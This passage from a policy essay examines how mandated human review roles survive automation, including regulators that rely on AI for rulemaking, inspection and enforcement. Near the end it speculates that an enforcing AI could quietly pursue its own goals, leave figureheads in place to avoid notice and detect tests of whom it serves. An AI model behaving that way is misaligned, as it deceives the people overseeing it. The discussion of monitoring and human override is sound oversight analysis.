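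Lobel also discusses California's attempts to require a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Supporters of a 2023 bill said it would protect both road safety and the state's 60,000 truckers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then vetoed a nearly identical bill in September 2024. Lobel agrees with him and argues that legislators should treat safety and job losses as separate questions. In her view, if the trucks are safer without an operator, the state should help the truckers in other ways.

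The argument for replacing people when AI does better is persuasive where people agree on what counts as better, as they do with car crashes. Lobel reports that a US safety agency attributes 94% of serious crashes to human error. Automated vehicles also make mistakes, so they might not prevent all of those crashes, but anyone can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. The argument is less persuasive where the human serves a purpose other than accuracy. A court might sentence people more consistently with AI, but some defendants would still feel that another person owed them a hearing.

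A duty to automate would reverse the sign of *p* in the inequality, since the firm would then risk a penalty for *keeping* the human. This may not require a new statute. Lobel points out that the law on negligence and workplace safety already refers to the state of the art, so a patient could sue a hospital that let a doctor overrule a more accurate system. The law might then require a firm to keep a human in some roles but treat the firm as negligent if that person used her power.

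### The case for each kind

The main strength of a mandate is that it protects a human's role even when her work is worth less than it costs. A mandate can also outlive its reasons, as Arkansas's full-crew law did when it protected the jobs of firemen on engines that had no fire to tend. This persistence has drawbacks, but it helps a human who becomes less useful every year. Repeal takes a majority, and the people who lose from a mandate may not care enough to assemble one.

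When a mandate does fail, a single vote can remove it from every firm in a state. If the firms kept their reviewers only to comply, all of those reviewers lose their protection at once. Mandates are also easier to block before they become law than to repeal afterward. Governor Newsom vetoed a requirement for human operators in California's self-driving trucks, whereas repealing one already in force would have taken a new bill.

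When a firm keeps a human reviewer because she catches expensive mistakes, it has its own reason to give her enough time, check that she is alert and act on what she finds. No inspector is needed to make sure she is more than a figurehead. The role also doesn't disappear everywhere at once, because each firm decides for itself whether to keep it.

Its weakness is that a human has to be better value than the alternatives, which is a harder test than being worth her cost. Suppose a receptionist brings a clinic $250,000 a year in patients who like her, and costs $200,000. Her benefit exceeds her cost by $50,000. Then a company offers a lifelike AI receptionist that keeps four fifths of that business for $10,000 a year. The clinic would gain $200,000 − $10,000 = $190,000 from the machine, so it replaces her, although she is still worth more than she costs. If *b*′ and *c*′ are the benefit and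 cost of the best substitute, the human stays only while

*b* − *c* > *b*′ − *c*′.

A mandate is immune to this, because a substitute doesn't satisfy a law that requires a person, however good or cheap it is.

Under competition, legal mandates seem likely to keep people in their posts longer than usefulness does, at least where firms can't easily move elsewhere. But mandates may not preserve those people's influence. While a human still improves the system's decisions, the firm's self-interest protects her influence better than most laws do, because the firm checks her work for its own sake. Once she no longer improves them, only a well-enforced rule requiring substantive review can preserve her power to decide differently from the system. By then, real review also puts the firm at the greatest disadvantage against a rival that has none, so the rule is hardest to enforce when the firm has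 no reason of its own to follow it.

### When both supports hold the role

Two reasons to keep a human role can sometimes be enough together when each is too weak alone. For the firm in the third row of the table, a real reviewer costs $400,000, and the regulator catches figureheads 10% of the time. Suppose an insurer offers to cut the firm's liability premium by $200,000 if a person really reviews the decisions.

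| What supports the role | Real reviewer | Figurehead | Nobody | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate only | $400,000 | $220,000 | $300,000 | Figurehead |
| Insurer only | $200,000 | $20,000 | $0 | Nobody |
| Both | $200,000 | $220,000 | $300,000 | Real reviewer |
| Both, but the insurer checks only that someone holds the post | $200,000 | $20,000 | $300,000 | Figurehead |

The last row shows that the insurer must be able to recognise a real review. It may be better at this than a regulator, since it loses money when it is wrong and can refuse cover without proving anything in court. Catalini and colleagues expect insuring AI's work to become a valuable business, which would give more companies a reason to develop ways of checking that reviews are real.

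How long a role with two supports lasts depends on whether it needs both or could survive on either. Suppose each support has a 5% chance of failing in any year, independently of the other, and never comes back. A role with one support lasts 20 years on average. A role that can survive on either of two supports lasts about 30 years, and one that needs both lasts about 10. The insurer's case is of the last kind, and the role wouldn't have lasted at all with only one support.

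The two supports, law and usefulness, are unlikely to be independent, because better AI makes the human less useful and gives firms a stronger motive to lobby for repeal. An estimate of thirty years is therefore too optimistic for a role that depends on the same firms for both. A role with both supports should last longest when they come from different groups. For example, patients may want a doctor to give them their diagnosis, while her profession defends her licence, and neither group profits from replacing her. Japan's emperor had a similar advantage after 1947, because the constitution protected his office and most of the public wanted it.

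Insurers provide less dependable support for human roles. An insurer will pay for a human reviewer only while she prevents losses, and a competitor with better data may offer the same cover without requiring a reviewer. If claims show that reviewers who override the system cause more losses than they prevent, the insurer could start charging firms extra for having them. The law would then require a firm to have a reviewer with real power, while its insurer charged it more whenever she used that power.

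## What happens to required roles when their enforcers rely on AI?

The cost model reduced the regulator to two fixed numbers, the chance of catching an empty post and the chance of catching a figurehead. But a regulator also employs people whose work AI can increasingly do. A legal requirement has an effect only if someone writes it, finds firms that may be breaking it, judges whether they are, punishes those that are, and decides from time to time whether to keep it. US officials or their staff have used AI, or planned to, at each of these steps. Most of these cases involve rules that don't concern human roles, so they are only indirect evidence of what will happen to directors and reviewers.

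### Writing the rule

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini model could draft regulations. ProPublica reports that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the writing, and one employee understood that the staff's job would be to proofread. The department's general counsel wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it hadn't yet published.

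In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would become law. Any proofreader would notice that omission, but she might miss it if a draft required a doctor to "sign" each denial where the old rule said "review". That change would turn a substance rule into a presence rule. The department also has fewer people to catch such changes, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers.

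US courts can overturn a regulation if it isn't the product of the agency's reasoning. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former federal officials warn that this could happen to rules written with AI. Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) describes a related concern that agencies will find such decisions harder to explain and defend. Court review protects a human role only if someone with an interest in it sues.

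### Finding breaches

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses AI to help decide where its inspectors go. In April 2026 it began testing one-day inspections, and it had done about 46 by the end of that month, according to FDA (2026). Most of them found nothing that called for action. The announcement doesn't mention AI, but the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the same day that the visits were for facilities "our AI is identifying as low risk", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings* (2026). The law firm King & Spalding connects the pilot with Elsa, the agency's internal AI system. When Elsa launched in 2025, Makary said that AI was helping inspectors find "high-yield inspection targets", as the regulatory affairs society RAPS reported.

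Human inspectors still make the visits and can extend them if they find a problem. An FDA official told a conference in May that an inspection driven entirely by AI remained theoretical, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026).

The AI may have its largest effect on breaches that nobody finds. The FDA plans to use data from the short visits to target later ones. If an inspector misses in one day what she would have found in a week, the facility's record improves, and the system may rate it as even safer next time. Full inspections of a few randomly chosen facilities would show whether this is happening.

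### Judging them

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Since January 2026, a pilot scheme called WISeR has paid private companies in six states to judge, with the help of AI, whether certain procedures meet Medicare's rules. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, according to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

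Medicare's regional contractors used to make these decisions. They still formally approve or deny each claim, but they now have to follow the company's finding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. The contractors are therefore figureheads. GAO could establish this from the scheme's published terms, which bind the contractors. Those terms can't show whether the companies' clinicians ever disagree with the AI, because on paper the clinicians are free to.

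Their employer has a reason to want them to accept refusals, because it earns a share of the spending its refusals avert and nothing from an approval. CMS limits this incentive by auditing decisions, paying only once per patient for each service, and withholding or taking back the payment if an appeal succeeds. But if a doctor gives up without appealing, the company can keep its payment for a wrong refusal unless an audit finds the error.

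### Punishing them

Refusing a Medicare claim is both the judgement and the penalty, because the provider loses the payment. Elsewhere, a person usually signs the penalty, and a judge can confirm or block it.

The clearest recent examples of reliance on AI at this step come from the courts. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. The judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley that a law clerk in Mississippi and an intern in New Jersey had used AI on the drafts. The Mississippi order had temporarily stopped the state from enforcing one of its laws. The judges said neither draft had gone through the usual checks before the court issued it. The errors came to light because the losing side's lawyers had a strong incentive to read the rulings closely.

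### Keeping or repealing the rule

In the summer of 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led, presented an AI tool called SweetREX to the US housing department. The tool would read every housing regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Lawyers would review the recommendations and staff would make the final decision, according to documents described by FedScoop.

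It isn't clear how much the department used SweetREX. The department hasn't commented on whether it deployed the tool, according to Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes unfettered use of AI to deregulate. But TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, citing the Washington Post, reported that a DOGE tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. One lawyer checking all of them in ten working days would have had less than five minutes for each. DOGE aimed to delete about 100,000 federal rules, and checking them at two hours each would take 100 lawyers a year.

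The evidence from the US Treasury is firmer because the department itself has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents for rescinding them, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The article predicts that agencies will keep using language models for rulemaking under later administrations.

Enforcers' use of AI threatens human roles required by regulation more than those required by statute, because an agency can repeal a regulation but only a legislature can repeal a statute. Roles required by statute are more exposed where the statute leaves the details to officials, as Colorado's does on what counts as real human review.

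### How reliance on AI could weaken a mandate

An inspector has to know what a real review involves to recognise one. In October 2025 FDA investigators visited a small drug manufacturer in Michigan. US rules require such a firm to have a quality unit, whose staff approve procedures and check the records of each batch before the firm sells it. According to FDA's subsequent warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the owner had used AI agents to write specifications and procedures without properly reviewing them. When the investigators told her that she should have validated her manufacturing process before selling anything, she said the AI agent had never told her this. The letter requires an "authorized human representative" of the quality unit to clear any AI output if production resumes.

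The investigators caught this because they knew a rule that the AI agent had left out. They also found insects and leaves in the building, which the paperwork would not have shown. An inspector who had learned the rules by asking a similar agent might have accepted the documents.

Inspectors who rely on AI can lose their skill, just as reviewers in firms can. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation misled them, even though they had the information to catch the mistake. It adds that the EU's AI Office must draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. Loss of skill is a risk if agencies let inspectors stop practising without AI. Agencies could instead require every inspector to handle some cases unaided, much as pilots practise flying by hand.

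#### When the enforcer and the firm share a model

Gemini is a commercial product, so if the Department of Transportation used it to write a rule, an airline could use the same model to interpret that rule. If the model's interpretation is wrong, the airline and the department may both wrongly believe that the airline is complying.

Suppose an insurer's AI system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. If the regulator's AI system misses one error in ten, it finds 180 of them. If the regulator uses the same model as the insurer, it might miss four errors in five and find only 40. The insurer would seem to have an error rate of 0.4%, although the true rate is 2%. If the regulator inspected the firms with the highest measured error rates, it would send its inspectors to firms whose models differed from its own.

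The size of this problem depends on how much the errors overlap. Buying from a different developer should reduce the overlap but probably wouldn't remove it, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

#### Who inspects the inspector?

An inspector's post is also a human role that the law requires or takes for granted. If an AI system chooses which firms to inspect, reads their logs and drafts the findings, and the inspector only signs, then she is a figurehead, even though her signature certifies that people at those firms make real decisions. The agency could appoint a supervisor to check that she still decides something, but the supervisor could become a figurehead too.

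Extra layers of inspection help only if they don't all miss the same cases. Suppose there are three inspectors in a row, each of whom misses 30% of figureheads. If their mistakes are independent, about 3% of figureheads get past all three, but the figure is 30% if the inspectors all rely on the same AI summary and make the same mistakes.

At least one official already expects people to retreat up this chain. According to ProPublica, a Department of Transportation technology manager said at a conference in January 2026 that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down. He predicted that humans would eventually fall back to monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions".

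#### A state that needs its citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why a government might stop wanting real inspectors. They argue that states' dependence on citizens for work, taxes and military service pushed governments to educate people and give them political rights. They compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so has less need to answer to its citizens. Such a state would lose little by ignoring doctors, drivers or voters who wanted human roles protected. Kulveit and colleagues expect that oversight boards might remain but struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy. Any review of those systems might itself depend on more AI.

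AI would also appeal to leaders because, if they can control it, it doesn't build its own power base or challenge them out of personal conviction. They could then do without officials such as an inspector who refuses to ignore a breach.

The argument assumes that governments protect people mainly because they need them. The oil-rich absolute monarchies fit this well, but Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. If Norway is the better guide, mandates and enforcers that are already strong when AI takes over the economy have a fair chance of lasting. But Norway's government still needs people to run its offices and staff its police, and a highly automated state might not.

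### How it could strengthen one

Regulators usually examine a small sample of decisions because human time is expensive. Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months. Checking them all at five minutes each would have taken a regulator's staff 25,000 hours, which would cost $2.5 million at $100 an hour. If an AI system could read a file for ten cents, the same check would cost $30,000. The system could also easily detect that the doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

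WISeR offers some evidence that this kind of checking changes behaviour. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study of WISeR's first six months from the medical journal JAMA. Compared with other states, the six pilot states saw the use of spinal steroid injections fall by about 15% and other targeted procedures by about 20%. The use of procedures that WISeR didn't cover did not change significantly.

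Delays may explain some of the fall. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. The study also doesn't show how many of the missing procedures would have helped the patient, because it only counts procedures. A check that takes few resources changes what people do, but it might discourage good care along with bad.

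The argument that checking takes little effort also assumes that a firm's records can show whether a review was real. Since the firm's AI may have written those records, the regulator would still need other tests, such as planting errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

#### AI that refuses to help

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, particularly in high-stakes settings such as government. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would carry out such orders for whoever they serve.

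An insurer might tell its AI system to write up 5,000 denials as though a doctor had reviewed each one. If the system refuses, the insurer has to find people to do it, who cost more and might tell others about it. A regulator's system could likewise refuse an illegal order to close a case against a minister's friend. Such refusals would restore some of the protection that societies get from officials and soldiers who can refuse orders.

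How much a law-following AI system protects a human role depends on the wording of the law. Section 155 of the UK Companies Act requires only a human director, so the system would have no reason under that section to refuse to help an owner recruit a figurehead. It might refuse to help the figurehead breach her separate duty as a director to use independent judgement. If a legislature repealed a mandate, the system would follow the repeal as faithfully as it had followed the mandate.

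The proposal assumes that developers can make AI systems obey the law reliably and that the systems will read it roughly as a court would. It also depends on nearly everyone using such systems, because otherwise the insurer will buy one that doesn't object.

#### Rules that last a million years

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly, and to run institutions that pursued those goals for at least millions of years. Digital storage allows exact copies and error correction. If people disagreed about what an instruction meant, the institution could consult a stored copy of the AI system that first interpreted it. Its AI staff wouldn't die or retire, and careful design could keep their aims from drifting.

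An institution like this could protect a human role for far longer than New Jersey has protected its pump attendants. But the argument depends on AI reliably pursuing the goals its designers give it, and on the institution being strong enough to resist every outside threat. Most of the world's economic and military powers could create such an institution by agreeing on it and giving it the means to defend itself.

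It would also preserve whatever its founders wrote, good or bad. If they wrote a presence rule, that rule could keep figureheads in office for a million years. Later generations might not be able to change their minds, as Arkansas voters did about firemen after 65 years.

### The same law at 50% and at 1%

The cost model's results depend heavily on which of these arguments is right. In its first version, a reviewer cost $200,000, a figurehead cost $20,000 and the fine was $2 million. The regulator caught 15% of empty posts and 5% of figureheads. AI could raise the chance of catching a figurehead to, say, 50%, because it can check every decision, or lower it to 1%, because the inspectors have lost their skill and the regulator's system shares the firm's blind spots.

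| Assumptions | Real reviewer | Figurehead | Nobody | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator catches 50% of figureheads | $200,000 | $1,020,000 | $300,000 | Real reviewer |
| Regulator catches 1% of figureheads | $200,000 | $40,000 | $300,000 | Figurehead |
| 50%, but a real reviewer costs $400,000 | $400,000 | $1,020,000 | $300,000 | Nobody |
| The same, but it also catches 50% of empty posts | $400,000 | $1,020,000 | $1,000,000 | Real reviewer |

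If the regulator catches half of all figureheads and half of all empty posts, the law can make a firm pay up to $1 million for a real reviewer. If the regulator catches only 1% of figureheads, the firm will pay no more than $40,000. A larger fine could make up for poor detection, but at a 1% detection rate it would have to exceed $18 million to make a $200,000 reviewer worthwhile for the firm.

An AI checker will also accuse some honest firms. Let *g* be the chance that the regulator wrongly fines a firm with a real reviewer. That firm then expects to pay *r* + *gF*, against *n* + *mF* for a firm with a figurehead, so a real reviewer is cheaper than a figurehead only if

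(*m* − *g*) × *F* > *r* − *n*.

If a real reviewer costs $180,000 more than a figurehead and the fine is $2 million, hiring the real reviewer saves a firm money only when *m* − *g*, the share of figureheads caught minus the share of honest firms fined, is more than 9 percentage points. The original regulator caught 5% of figureheads and never fined an honest firm. A system that catches 50% of figureheads but also fines 45% of honest firms gives firms no more reason to hire a real reviewer, because the difference is still 5 points. Someone therefore has to check the accusations, and the agency could leave that human role empty too.

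### Whom does the enforcing AI serve?

Detecting every figurehead helps only if the system acts on what it finds. Suppose a regulator's AI reads an insurer's logs and concludes that the doctor who signs the claim denials decides nothing.

| Whom the system serves | When it reports the doctor |
|---|---|
| The law as written | When the law requires a real review, but not when it requires only a signature |
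| The agency's leaders | When they want the rule enforced |
| Its vendor | When reporting her is good for the vendor's business |
| Its own ends | When reporting her helps it towards them |

SweetREX was set up to serve leaders' aims. According to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), its makers programmed it to find rules that imposed costs on private enterprise, limited innovation or used race-based classifications. A rule that makes insurers pay doctors to review denials would meet the first criterion, regardless of its effect on patients. Elected leaders are entitled to change policy, and a tool that helps them isn't improper in itself. But human officials can object, delay or resign when leaders ignore a law that is still in force, while an AI system will object or delay only if someone designed it to.

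In WISeR the vendor's interest is plain because its pay depends on refusals. A vendor's interest may be harder to see when an agency buys a general-purpose model from a company that also sells to the firms the agency regulates. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulatory law, argues that one part of the US government's purchasing rules is poorly suited to making vendors disclose their training data, model weights and audit logs. Without that information, an agency would struggle to find out whether a model was more lenient toward the vendor's other customers.

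The last row of the table is the most speculative. Nothing in the cases above suggests that a regulator's AI is pursuing its own goals, but developers can't yet fully rule this out for the systems they build. An AI that wanted control would have a reason to leave figureheads in place, because an empty post attracts attention.

An observer can't tell whom a system serves while it treats everyone the same way. A tester could invent cases where the answer should depend on whom the system serves, such as a clear breach by the vendor's largest customer, or by a firm whose owner is close to the minister. A system that serves the law should report both like any other breach. A capable system might detect the test, though, so the tester would also have to investigate real cases the system had closed.

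### Does a human have to stay outside the chain?

Someone has to notice when the enforcing AI stops serving the law, using evidence from outside that system. A second AI system from another developer could do much of this monitoring, probably better than a person. But if the two systems disagree, someone has to decide which to believe. If no human can, people will keep their roles only as long as the systems in charge protect them. So at least one human, and preferably many, should be able to investigate and overrule these systems without depending on them. They could use AI to sort through the records, as long as they could check some of its work themselves.

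WISeR shows who might do this, and how little power each may have. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the government. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports on letters the group released in October. Between January and March, CMS had warned four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or suspicious denials. One company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, when the limit was three days. Another had "denial patterns that raise questions".

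People inside the agency had therefore noticed the problems within weeks, but the public had to wait at least seven months to read the letters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation could force the government to hand over documents but couldn't change WISeR. GAO ruled that the government should have submitted the scheme to Congress before starting it, but the scheme carried on. The Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee approved a ban on funding it, but the bill then stalled.

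A judge combines more of these powers than anyone else. She can order a firm to produce records, have its staff questioned under oath and strike down a decision. In the US federal courts, no agency can dismiss her or cut her pay. But she has to wait for someone to bring a case and read the draft ruling before she signs it.

To be more than a figurehead herself, an outsider would need to be able to:

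- get original records and question staff without the agency's permission;
- judge at least some cases without AI;
- suspend a decision until she has an answer;
- keep her post and her budget when the agency dislikes what she finds.

The power to get records is only useful if the records exist. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports US National Archives guidance that the usual record-keeping rules don't apply to AI used for "personal convenience". If an inspector asked a chatbot whether a doctor's review looked real, and her agency treated that as personal convenience, an outsider might later find the inspector's signature but no record of the exchange.

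The law can create a post outside the institution, but that post can become a formality in all the ways that a reviewer's can. Outsiders with their own reasons to investigate would help. A hospital that Medicare hasn't paid or a patient waiting for an operation will investigate without any legal duty, and can tell that something is wrong without reading a log. In the two court cases of 2025, lawyers whose clients stood to lose caught the errors. None of these outsiders can overrule anyone, so they need a judge or a legislature willing to act on their complaints. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a state could lose that willingness once it no longer needs the people who complain.
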